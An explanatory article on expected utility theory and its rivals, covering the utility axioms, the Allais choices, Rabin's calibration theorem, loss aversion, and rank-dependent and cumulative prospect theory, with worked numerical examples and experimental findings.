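# Risk attitudes, bounded utility and the alternatives to maximizing expected utility

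## What expected utility theory says

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose between options whose outcomes are uncertain. Each possible outcome of an option is given a number, its utility. The option's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome, and a person should choose the option with the highest expected utility. The theory applies whatever she cares about, whether that is money, her children or the lives of strangers.

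Economists use expected utility theory to explain and predict behaviour, but its predictions often fail. These failures do not settle whether people should maximize expected utility, given what they want and believe. Philosophers and some economists disagree about this normative question.

### Gambles and their averages

An outcome is a description of how things turn out, in every respect that matters to the chooser. A gamble is an option that yields different outcomes with different probabilities. Surgery, pension plans and roulette are all gambles in this sense, which many authors call "lotteries" or "prospects". A chooser prefers one gamble to another if they judge it more desirable, and is indifferent if they judge the two equally desirable.

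Suppose a gamble g yields outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ that sum to 1. Let u be the chooser's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of g is then

EU(g) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker who puts the probability of rain at 0.6. If she takes her umbrella, she stays dry but has to carry it whatever the weather, which has utility 5. If she leaves it at home, she gets either a soaking (utility 0) or a dry walk with free hands (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, while leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

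If we change the utilities to 8 for dry and free, 4 for dry and burdened, and 2 for wet, she still ranks the three outcomes in the same order. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the theory now recommends leaving it. Applying the theory therefore requires the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking, and it is not obvious how to find those sizes.

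### Utility as a measure built from preferences

At the beginning of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists concluded that nobody could measure utility. The lecture notes *Preference* illustrate the problem with drinks. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit her choices, but 100, 0 and −8 fit them equally well. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way to measure utility, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. Both methods use a person's choices between gambles as well as between sure things.

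The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1. She is offered either Bangkok for certain or a gamble that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and the probability is adjusted until she is indifferent. If that happens when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 0.75. The same method works for outcomes better than Cardiff. If she is indifferent between Cardiff for certain and a gamble that gives a better place with probability x and Amsterdam otherwise, the better place has utility 1/x. For example, it has utility 2 if x is one half.

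The zero and unit of a utility scale are conventional, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 1 and Cardiff's at 5, Bangkok's becomes 4, and the ranking of gambles stays the same.

Most decision theorists now use "utility" to mean only a number that records what a person prefers, including their preferences between gambles, and not an amount of good. Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians used the word to mean pleasure or happiness. In the modern sense, Bangkok's utility of 0.75 does not imply that Bangkok would give the traveller three quarters of the pleasure of Cardiff. Nor does it allow comparisons between people, since two travellers may share all these numbers even if one would love Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. The philosopher John Broome uses "utility" in a sense closer to the older one, to mean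 how good an outcome objectively is, but he too ties betterness to what a rational person would prefer.

A further problem is that the 0.75 came from a risky choice, so it reflects everything that influenced the traveller in that choice, including any plain dislike of taking chances. Much of the later argument depends on this.

### The four axioms

The method works only for someone whose preferences meet certain conditions, which von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out. Later authors usually state these conditions as four axioms, in slightly different forms.

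Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is easy to satisfy when the options are two investment portfolios, but much harder when they are teaching two more people to read and enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. Many philosophers doubt that a rational person must rank such options or be indifferent between them. A common weaker requirement, due to Richard Jeffrey, is that a person with gaps in her preferences should be able to fill them without violating the other axioms.

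Transitivity requires that someone who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. An exercise in *Preference* describes Maurice, who violates this requirement. He prefers Rome to the mountains because the mountains frighten him, staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains to staying at home because staying would be cowardly. If Maurice starts with a ticket to Rome, he will pay a little to swap it for staying at home, a little more to swap that for the mountains, and a little more again to get Rome back. He ends up with the ticket he started with, having made three payments. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave him certainly worse off.

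Maurice can reply, in the spirit of Broome's treatment of such cases, that staying at home is cowardly if he has refused the mountains but not if he has refused Rome. The two are therefore different outcomes, and his preferences do not form a circle. The same kind of reply comes up again with the Allais choices below.

Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. It follows that however terrible an outcome is, a small enough chance of it can be worth taking for a modest gain. People often balk at this when A is a gain of ten dollars and C is their own death. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out, the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, despite the tiny chance of being killed.

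The last axiom, independence, is the most disputed. It says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two is preferred. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, and a coin will decide what she drinks. On tails she gets milk regardless. Independence requires her to prefer "tea on heads, milk on tails" to "coffee on heads, milk on tails", however she feels about milk. The expected utility formula satisfies this axiom because if two gambles both give C with probability q, then q × u(C) appears in both sums and cancels out when they are compared.

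In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson adds a fifth condition, which many presentations leave unstated, that only the final probabilities count. A prize of £5,000 for three heads in a row must be worth the same as £5,000 for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight, since both chances are one in eight. Someone who values the coin tosses more because they enjoy the suspense violates this condition, so the theory doesn't allow for a taste for gambling as such.

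Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if she always ranks gambles by the average of a single utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem means only that she can be represented as maximizing an average. She need not calculate it or feel anything that corresponds to the numbers.

This is why debates about maximizing expected utility often become debates about the axioms. An older defence, that people who maximize expected utility do better in the long run, has lost some supporters. The argument from the theorem assumes that a rational person's preferences obey the axioms and that the function the theorem delivers is her real utility function. Critics have disputed both assumptions.

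### Risk in money, and dominance

An expected utility maximizer is always neutral about risk in utility. A gamble with an average utility of 7 is as good to her as a sure outcome with utility 7. She can still seek or avoid risk in money, or in anything else that comes in quantities.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that an agent finds as good as the gamble. Take a coin toss that pays £100 or nothing, with an average payoff of £50. A person who is risk-neutral about money values it at £50. Someone whose utility is the square root of the number of pounds gets an average utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Since 5 is the square root of 25, her certainty equivalent is £25. She is risk-averse because she values the gamble below its average payoff. Her utility function is concave, meaning that each further pound adds less utility than the one before. For an expected utility maximizer,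 being risk-averse about money is the same as having a concave utility function for money, and economists have developed measures of risk aversion based on how sharply that function curves.

Some comparisons do not depend on how the curve bends. One gamble statewise dominates another if it is at least as good however things turn out and better in at least one case. For example, a ticket that pays £11 on heads and £5 on tails statewise dominates one that pays £10 on heads and £5 on tails. First-order stochastic dominance depends only on the chances of reaching each level of value. One gamble dominates another in this sense if its chance is at least as high for every level and higher for some level. A ticket that pays £10 on heads and £6 on tails does not statewise dominate one that pays £5 on heads and £10 on tails, because the second pays more on tails. But the first stochastically dominates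 the second, because both give an even chance of £10 and the first otherwise pays £6 rather than £5. Anyone who maximizes expected utility, and whose utility rises with money, will prefer the stochastically dominant gamble as long as the expected utilities are finite.

### The sure-thing principle and the Allais choices

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but outside casinos they rarely are. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage started instead from possible states of the world and preferences among acts, where an act fixes an outcome for each state. From a longer list of axioms he derived a utility function and a unique set of probabilities, which represent the agent's degrees of belief. The idea is that someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails thinks heads is more likely.

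Savage's counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome whenever an event does not occur, the preference between them should depend only on their outcomes when it does. Suppose someone is choosing between a refundable train ticket and a refundable car hire for a meeting that may be cancelled. If it is cancelled, she gets her money back and spends the day at home either way. According to the principle, she should ignore that possibility and compare the two journeys. Her preference should also stay the same if she would spend the day at the beach instead, whichever she booked.

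A year before Savage's book came out, the French economist Maurice Allais published examples in which many people choose differently. The payoffs below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), and are laid out as a draw of one ticket from a hundred.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
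|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Offered A or B, most people take A, the certain million. Offered C or D, most take D. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. Subtract 0.89u(1) from both sides of the comparison between A and B, and 0.89u(0) from both sides of the comparison between C and D:

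A over B requires 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

D over C requires 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

No numbers satisfy both lines, however steeply the utility of money falls off, or even if it doesn't fall off at all. The table also shows where the sure-thing principle comes in. A pays the same as B on tickets 1 to 89, and C pays the same as D. Without that column, A is the same gamble as C, and B is the same as D.

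People can give reasons for this pattern, so it may not be a simple mistake. Someone who chooses gamble B and draws ticket 100 gets nothing after turning down a certain million. Under C and D the likely result is nothing anyway, so it seems reasonable to accept a slightly higher chance of nothing in return for a chance at five million.

Briggs (2015), reviewing the philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, lists the available responses: give up the theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the conflict disappears. Savage called his own preferences irrational. According to Stefánsson, he made the Allais choices, decided that he had made a mistake, and reasoned his way back to his axioms. Those who redescribe the outcomes say that ticket 100 in gamble B pays "nothing, plus regret", which is a different outcome from the plain nothing in D, so the algebra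 no longer shows a conflict. Buchak gives up the theory. That so many people choose A and D counts heavily against expected utility as psychology. The number of people who choose this way doesn't challenge it as a guide to rational choice, but someone who understands the algebra and still wants A and D does.

### Two disputes

The first dispute is whether a utility function can capture attitudes to risk. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* illustrates it with a much simpler choice than Allais's, between £50 for certain and a coin toss for £100 or nothing. An expected utility maximizer who takes the £50 must get more than half as much utility from £50 as from £100. But someone might insist that every pound is worth the same to her and still take the £50 because she dislikes leaving things to chance. Either she is wrong about her own utilities, or she is irrational, or the theory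 leaves something out.

The second is whether averages can guide choice when the stakes have no limit. If a chance x of getting some prize is as good as a sure thing with utility 1, the prize has utility 1/x. If there is such a prize for every x, however small, then utility has no upper limit, and a one-in-a-billion chance of a good enough prize is better than any ordinary good that is certain. If gambles can also have infinitely many outcomes, the average utility can be infinite, as in the St Petersburg game, where the payoffs double without end, or it may not exist at all.

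## Risk aversion as diminishing utility

Most economists explain risk aversion by a concave utility function for money, without appealing to any separate attitude to risk. Someone with such a function prefers $50 for certain to a coin toss for $100 or nothing. She spends her first dollars on what she needs most and her later ones on things she could do without, so losing the $50 would lower her utility by more than gaining another $50 would raise it.

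The same reasoning explains why people buy insurance. Suppose someone owns $120,000, of which $100,000 is her house, and the house has a 1% chance of burning down this year. Her average loss is $1,000. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, she will pay up to about $2,130 for full cover, and an insurer that covers many houses can profit at any price between those two figures. Even if she doesn't dislike uncertainty as such, she has reason to buy cover because $100,000 would matter far more to her after a fire than the premium does now. If she also worries about fires, a defender of the orthodox view can count the worry as part of the outcome.

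### Measuring risk aversion

Write u′(w) for marginal utility, the extra utility per extra dollar at wealth w, and u″(w) for the rate at which marginal utility changes as wealth grows. For a risk-averse person u″ is negative. It can't serve as a measure of risk aversion by itself, because doubling every utility doubles u″ without changing any choice. The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt therefore divided it by marginal utility:

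A(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w).

The coefficient of absolute risk aversion, A(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w), stays the same whatever zero and unit we choose for utility. For a small gamble with variance σ², the certainty equivalent is roughly ½σ²A(w) below the average payoff. A coin toss for $100 or nothing has a variance of 2,500, so someone with A = 0.01 values it at about $12.50 less than its average of $50.

Multiplying A(w) by wealth gives relative risk aversion, which describes a person's attitude to gambles over fractions of her wealth.

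The discount for risk depends on the variance, so it shrinks with the square of the stakes. If we cut every payoff to a tenth, the average gain falls to a tenth but the discount falls to about a hundredth. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, credit Arrow and Pratt with the general result that an expected utility maximizer with a smooth utility function accepts any favourable gamble once it is small enough.

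### Three common utility functions

Economists mostly use a few standard utility functions. Logarithmic utility, u(w) = ln w, has A(w) = 1/w and a relative risk aversion of 1 at every level of wealth. It belongs to the family with constant relative risk aversion, u(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ is the relative risk aversion and the logarithm replaces the formula at γ = 1. People with these utilities take bigger risks in dollars as they get richer.

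Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), utility is u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), and A(w) equals α at every level of wealth. Extra wealth multiplies the exponential term by the same factor in every option, so it never changes a choice between gambles.

Someone with logarithmic utility and $1,000 who takes the coin toss for $100 or nothing ends up with $1,000 or $1,100. Her average utility equals the utility of having √(1,000 × 1,100), or $1,048.81, so she values the toss at $48.81. Someone with CARA utility and α = 0.01 values it at $37.99, because the average utility of the payoffs is ½(1 − e^(−1)), about 0.316, and a sure $37.99 has the same utility.

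| Wealth before the toss | Logarithmic | Constant relative, γ = 2 | CARA, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $41.42 | $33.33 | $37.99 |
| $1,000 | $48.81 | $47.62 | $37.99 |
| $100,000 | $49.99 | $49.98 | $37.99 |

Someone with $100,000 and either of the first two curves values the toss within about two cents of its average payoff. The CARA agent is noticeably cautious at every level of wealth, and extremely cautious about large bets. As the prize grows without limit, the amount she considers an even chance of winning it to be worth approaches ln 2/0.01, or $69.31, so she would prefer a certain $70 to a coin toss for a billion dollars.

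### Rabin's theorem

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this kind of trouble doesn't depend on the CARA formula. His theorem applies to any expected utility maximizer whose marginal utility never rises with wealth. Suppose that, at every level of wealth, she refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110. This seems a modest degree of caution. It implies

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100),

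so the next $110 is worth no more to her than the last $100. Marginal utility at w + 110 can be no higher than the average over the $110, and marginal utility at w − 100 can be no lower than the average over the $100. So marginal utility at the upper point is at most 10/11 of what it is at the lower one, $210 below. The reduction compounds. After 115 such steps, when she is $24,150 richer, a dollar is worth less than a fifty-thousandth of what it was.

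To see what this does to large bets, write r for the utility of her last $100, between w − 100 and w. The next $110 is worth at most r. Since dollars decline in value, the top $100 of that $110 is worth at most 10/11 of it. She also refuses the bet at w + 110, so the following $110 is worth no more than that top $100, which is at most (10/11)r. Each further $110 shrinks in the same way, and the total value of all possible gains is at most

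r + (10/11)r + (10/11)²r + … = 11r.

Now divide the $1,000 below w into five blocks of $200. The top block is worth at least 2r, because its upper half is worth r and its lower half at least as much. At w − 200 she refuses the bet again, so the $100 just below that point is worth at least as much as the $110 just above it. That $110 lies lower on the curve than her last $100, so it is worth at least 1.1r. The second block is therefore worth at least 2.2r. The same step repeats for each block, and the loss of $1,000 costs her at least

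2r × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 12.2r.

This is more than any gain could be worth. She must refuse an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum at all.

Rabin tabulated the results for several small bets. Each column below is for someone who refuses, at every wealth level, an even bet to lose $100 or gain the amount at the top. She must then also refuse an even bet to lose the amount on the left or gain the amount in the entry.

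| Loss in the larger bet | $101 | $105 | $110 | $125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $400 | $420 | $550 | $1,250 |
| $1,000 | $1,010 | $1,570 | any sum | any sum |
| $4,000 | $5,750 | any sum | any sum | any sum |
| $10,000 | any sum | any sum | any sum | any sum |

Rabin's argument still works if someone refuses the small bet only up to a certain level of wealth. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* repeats one of Rabin's examples. Someone who refuses to risk $100 for an even chance of $105 at all wealth levels up to $350,000 must, when she has $340,000, refuse to risk $4,000 for an even chance of $635,670.

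### Does anyone refuse the small bet at every wealth level?

People with the standard curves don't satisfy Rabin's premise. Someone with logarithmic utility refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 only if she owns $1,100 or less. With γ = 2, the limit is $2,200. Someone who owns $300,000 would need a γ of about 270 to refuse the bet.

*Rejecting small gambles under expected utility* (Palacios-Huerta and Serrano, 2006) defends expected utility against the objection that refusing small bets implies absurd refusals of large, very favourable ones. If a person would refuse the same small bet at every level of wealth in a range, her risk aversion must be above some minimum. The paper compares that minimum with empirical estimates and finds that the absurd results require degrees of risk aversion that nobody has observed. An expected utility maximizer with realistic risk aversion would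 start accepting the small bet as she got richer.

Safra and Segal (2006) answer in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* that the range can be much shorter than Rabin's. Suppose someone refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110 at every wealth level in a $20,000 range. At the bottom of that range, she must also refuse an even bet to lose $3,450 or gain $10 million. She won't pay four cents for a one-in-100,000 chance of $10 million, although that chance is worth $100 on average. If the range is $30,000, then at the top of it she turns down a gamble that pays $1 million with probability 1,699/1,700 and otherwise costs her $30,000. It is much harder to insist that a cautious person would change her mind about the $100 bet after her wealth rose by $20,000 than after it rose by $300,000.

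The defence also creates a problem for the orthodox view. If people with realistic utility curves accept the small bet, diminishing utility can't explain why so many people refuse it. Even rich people refuse such bets. Mu and colleagues cite a survey by Barberis, Huang and Thaler of clients of an American bank, whose median wealth was above $10 million. 71% said they would refuse a hypothetical bet with an even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550. For diminishing utility to explain that refusal by a client with exactly $10 million, the client's relative risk aversion would have to be about 1,800.

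A direct test has to offer the same person small bets around many different sums. Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?*, did this with students in Germany and India. Each student made six choices, in random order, between a sure amount and an even gamble that would leave her slightly above or below it. For the 41 students in Magdeburg, the sure amounts ranged from €3,000 to €110,000, and the gamble added €110 or took away €100. The experimenters couldn't pay such sums outright, so they arranged a casino bet that gave a small chance of real payment. In Calcutta, 30 students could gain 30 rupees or lose 20, and another 40 could gain 90 or lose 50. At the time, 50 rupees was a day's pay for a student.

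After allowing for mistakes in individual choices, Cox and colleagues estimated that 54% of the Magdeburg students had the pattern of refusals that leads to absurd results. In Calcutta the estimates were 43% to 48% for the smaller bets and 81% to 82% for the larger ones. If a student who preferred the sure amount all six times in the 30-rupee experiment maximized expected utility, they would also have to prefer 1,000 rupees to a coin flip between 100 rupees and more than 10²² rupees. The samples were small, and six choices can only suggest what a student would do at the amounts in between. But a substantial share of people seem to satisfy Rabin's premise over a wide range of amounts.

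Armendt doubts the premise for a different reason. The theorem is a serious problem for an economist who wants one curve to describe many people, or one person over many years. But a theory of individual rationality is about one person's preferences at one time, so the premise concerns what she now thinks she should do if she were richer. Armendt says that he would turn down the $100 bet today but would take it if he had $100,000 more. He accepts that becoming rich might change his preferences so that he would still refuse, but those later preferences would belong to a different utility function.

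The theorem is therefore not a problem for someone with Armendt's preferences, provided they start accepting the bet soon enough as they get richer. Safra and Segal's ranges are shorter than Rabin's, so Armendt would have to start accepting it well before he was $20,000 richer. He claims only that Rabin's result is less damaging for individuals than it first appears, not that curved utility accounts for all risk aversion.

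### Utility of changes

Rabin's derivation combines refusals at many levels of wealth into facts about a single curve, which works only if the curve assigns utility to total wealth. According to Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, Cox and Sadiraj reply that expected utility of wealth has this problem but expected utility of income does not. If the outcomes are "gain $110" and "lose $100", refusing the bet at a hundred levels of wealth shows the same thing each time, that a loss of $100 hurts more than a gain of $110 pleases. These refusals imply nothing about bets involving millions. The axioms of expected utility don't require outcomes to be amounts of total wealth, and the economist Ariel Rubinstein has suggested using the name "expected utility" for theories based on income too.

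Rabin thought that people refuse the small bet out of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 77 students in Rotterdam, most of them studying finance. Of these students, 88% refused a bet with even chances of losing €10 or gaining €11. Their choices between other gambles showed no curvature of utility over such small sums.

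Bleichrodt and colleagues then checked whether the students refused because they gave too little weight to the chance of winning. For each student, they measured the probability of winning that would receive a decision weight of one half, which averaged 0.63. They then offered each student the bet again at that student's own probability, and 74% refused it, even though the bet gains €3.23 on average at a probability of 0.63.

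They also described the same final amounts in two ways. In one version, a student would receive €11 and then choose between keeping it and taking a roughly even bet to lose €10 or gain €11. In the other, she would receive €1 and then choose between another €10 for certain and a roughly even chance of €21 or nothing. In both versions, the safe option would leave her with €11 and the risky one with €22 or €1. But 78% chose the safe option in the first version and 62% in the second. Someone who cared only about final wealth would choose the same way both times.

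Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that loss aversion explains Rabin's paradox. The refusals at 63% odds are good evidence against the simpler explanations. The gap of 16 percentage points between the two descriptions is weaker evidence for loss aversion, because it comes from one small sample and most students still played safe when no option involved a loss.

Measuring gains and losses from a fixed point doesn't solve the problem, though. The sure amounts in Magdeburg were gains of up to €110,000, so someone with a single utility curve for income measured from zero runs into Rabin's problem again. She avoids it only if her reference point moves, so that she treats the €50,000 on offer as already hers and sees the bet as a gain or loss from there. Bleichrodt and colleagues calculate that, in that case, giving losses 1.8 times the weight of gains is enough to accommodate all the German and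 Indian results.

People plausibly judge outcomes against a moving reference point, but this is hard to defend as a guide to rational choice. The Rotterdam students' choices changed with a description that didn't affect what they would take home. Armendt suggests that a rational person may care about the difference between gaining and losing, even though many of the ways people set the reference point, such as by the wording of a question, are irrational. This leaves open which reference point a rational person should use.

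Judging each bet by itself, which economists call narrow framing, has another drawback. Mu and colleagues report a theorem of Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker that anyone who does this, and whose preferences don't have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), will sometimes make choices that together give her a stochastically dominated result. CARA is the exception because background wealth doesn't affect a CARA agent's choices.

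### Doubts about the coin

Rabin assumed that the chooser gives each side of the coin a probability of one half. A more recent reply, Whitmeyer's *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024), drops this assumption and treats probability as the chooser's own degree of belief, which an observer may not know. Someone who turns down a bet to lose $100 or gain $110 may simply think she is likely to lose. Even with no risk aversion, she should refuse if she puts her chance of winning below 100/210, or about 48%.

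Whitmeyer proves that a risk-averse person must then refuse another bet on the same event only if its possible loss is at least as large and its ratio of gain to loss is no better. So she must refuse to risk $1,000 for $1,100 but may accept if the gain is $1,200, and none of Rabin's absurd conclusions follow.

The reply is less convincing for a coin or a pair of dice that the chooser can inspect. Whitmeyer answers, following the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, that she needn't adopt the probabilities an experimenter announces. But if she refuses both the bet on heads and the same bet on tails, suspicion of the coin can't by itself explain both refusals.

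### Rival theories and background risk

If diminishing utility can't explain caution about small stakes, a theory that represents attitudes to risk separately from utility might do better. Some of these theories easily pass Rabin's original test. In a rank-dependent theory, the weight of an outcome depends partly on how it compares with the gamble's other outcomes. A person can therefore value every dollar equally and still refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, as long as she gives the gain a weight of 10/21 or less. This weighting doesn't force her to refuse gambles with enormous possible gains.

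Safra and Segal (2006) show that Rabin's argument also counts against several other rivals to expected utility, which weaken the independence axiom but still evaluate final wealth. Their extension requires these theories to be smooth in a certain sense, and risk aversion to change in a regular way as gambles improve. Rank-dependent theories are not smooth in this sense because they have a kink at sure amounts. As a result, the amount a person would pay to avoid a small risk shrinks in proportion to the stakes instead of with their square.

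The published version, *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008), closes much of this gap by adding background risk, the uncertainty a person already faces about her job, savings or health. Someone with such risks never starts from a sure amount. A small bet only slightly changes her existing spread of possible fortunes, so the kink no longer exempts her from the result. Mu and colleagues state the result for all risk-averse preferences that meet a weak smoothness condition. Anyone with such preferences who refuses a small favourable bet whatever background risk she faces must also refuse hugely favourable large ones.

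Refusing "whatever background risk she faces" is a strong premise. Bleichrodt and colleagues cite a contrary 2015 result by Freeman, that unequal weighting of probabilities can still account for the refusals when background risk is included. Safra and Segal suggest in *Are Universal Preferences Possible?* that the shared assumption is at fault, and that people may have no single set of preferences over final wealth that governs every choice.

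Mu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the chooser is risk-averse. They calculate that if her wealth already varies with a standard deviation of $200, and large losses are not too rare, accepting an even bet to lose $10 or gain $11 stochastically dominates refusing it. Someone with $100,000 in an American index fund faces a daily standard deviation of about $1,000. If she still refuses the bet, either she is ignoring the fund when she decides or she is choosing a dominated option.

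## Risk aversion as a separate attitude

A theory can represent caution through the weight it gives each outcome, without changing the utilities. Psychologists and economists developed this idea to describe how people choose. Lara Buchak later defended a version of it as an account of how a rational person may choose.

### Weighting probabilities without breaking dominance

The obvious method is to replace each probability p with a weight w(p) and otherwise calculate as before. The psychologist Ward Edwards discussed a rule of this kind in the 1950s, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built one into prospect theory, published in 1979.

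Weighting each outcome's probability separately goes wrong even in simple cases. Suppose w(0.05) = 0.132 and w(0.10) = 0.186, so that small chances count for more than their probability. The first gamble gives a 10% chance of $100. The second gives a 5% chance of $100 and a separate 5% chance of $99, so the first stochastically dominates it. But for someone who values every dollar equally, the first is worth 0.186 × $100, or $18.60, and the second is worth 0.132 × $100 + 0.132 × $99, or about $26. Raising the $99 prize to $100 merges the two 5% chances into one 10% chance, which reduces the second gamble's value to $18.60.

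Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, shows that this doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Unless w(p) always equals p, there must be two probabilities whose weights don't add up to the weight of their sum, and these can be used to construct a case like the one above. Kahneman and Tversky knew about the problem. They assumed that people notice and discard dominated gambles before evaluating the rest, an assumption most economists found ad hoc.

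The Australian economist John Quiggin published a better solution in 1982. His rule transforms the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, and finds the outcome's own weight by subtraction:

weight of x = w(chance of at least x) − w(chance of better than x).

In the second gamble, the $100 prize still has a weight of 0.132. The $99 prize now has w(0.10) − w(0.05), or about 0.055. Together they have the same weight as a single 10% chance, so the gamble is worth about five cents less than the first one, as it should be. The weights add up to 1, and each is positive as long as w is increasing, so improving any outcome always improves the gamble.

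This is the rule behind the rank-dependent theories that pass Rabin's original test. Quiggin gave an example of why an outcome's rank should matter. A worker's wage is equally likely to be any whole-cent amount from $20,000.01 to $21,000, and he also has a one-in-100,000 chance of winning a job that pays $1 million. Each exact wage is about as unlikely as the job. He may well give the job more weight than its probability, but it would be odd for him to do the same for a wage of $20,439.72.

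### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, adopted the rank-dependent rule and called the result cumulative prospect theory. Unlike Quiggin's theory, it measures gains and losses from a reference point and includes loss aversion. Further gains or losses also matter less the further they are from the reference point. For an amount x, the value is

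v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For losses the ranking starts from the bottom, so the weight of a loss is w(chance of at least this bad) minus w(chance of worse).

These numbers are median estimates for 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Over three one-hour sessions, each student used a computer to choose between a gamble and a series of sure amounts. For each gamble, the experimenters took the point at which the student switched as her certainty equivalent.

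To price an even chance of $100, we find w(0.5), which is about 0.42. Since 100^0.88 is 57.5, the gamble's value is 0.42 × 57.5, or about 24.2. A sure $37 has the same value, and the students' median answer was $36. For a 5% chance of $100, where w(0.05) is about 0.13, the formula gives $10 and the students' median answer was $14. The table shows their median answers for gambles with one possible gain or loss of $100.

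| Chance of the $100 | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain or loss | $5 | $25 | $50 | $75 | $95 |
| Sure gain judged as good | $14 | $25 | $36 | $52 | $78 |
| Sure loss judged as bad | $8 | $23.50 | $42 | $63 | $84 |

The students overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones. With losses, they would pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of losing $100, but they preferred a 95% chance of losing $100 to a sure loss of $90. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed all four parts of this pattern. The pattern explains how the same person can buy both lottery tickets and insurance, a combination that is difficult to explain with a theory that gives each person a single concave utility function.

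The formulas summarize the data only roughly. The median student required a possible gain of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. With the median estimates, the formulas predict about $274.

The weighting function also helps explain the Allais choices. Raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds about 0.088 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.009. An extra percentage point therefore matters about ten times as much to someone who is already nearly certain of a million dollars as to someone who will probably get nothing.

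Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in choices with no stated probabilities. They asked 156 money managers to choose between $25,000 for certain and a gamble on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The gamble paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. Sixty-eight percent of the managers took the sure money. In a second choice, both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, and were otherwise unchanged. This time 77% took the riskier option. Fifty-three percent took the sure money the first time and the riskier option the second, which violates the sure-thing principle.

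### Do the weights really depend on rank?

The basic findings are robust. Ruggeri and colleagues repeated 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages (*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, 2020). They adjusted the sums of money to current values and asked every participant all 17 questions. The original results held for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 between-question comparisons on which the theory was based. The effects were mostly smaller than in 1979.

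This supports the claim that people don't treat probabilities as expected utility theory requires, but it is weak evidence for rank dependence. The 1979 theory was meant for gambles with at most two nonzero outcomes, and for many such gambles weighting probabilities separately gives the same results as Quiggin's rule. An experimenter needs gambles with more outcomes to tell the two apart.

In *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) designed a test using gambles with three payoffs, X, Y and Z, where Z is the lowest. They raised Y slightly and measured how much they had to reduce Z to make the person indifferent between the new gamble and the old one. The more weight the person gives Y relative to Z, the larger this reduction.

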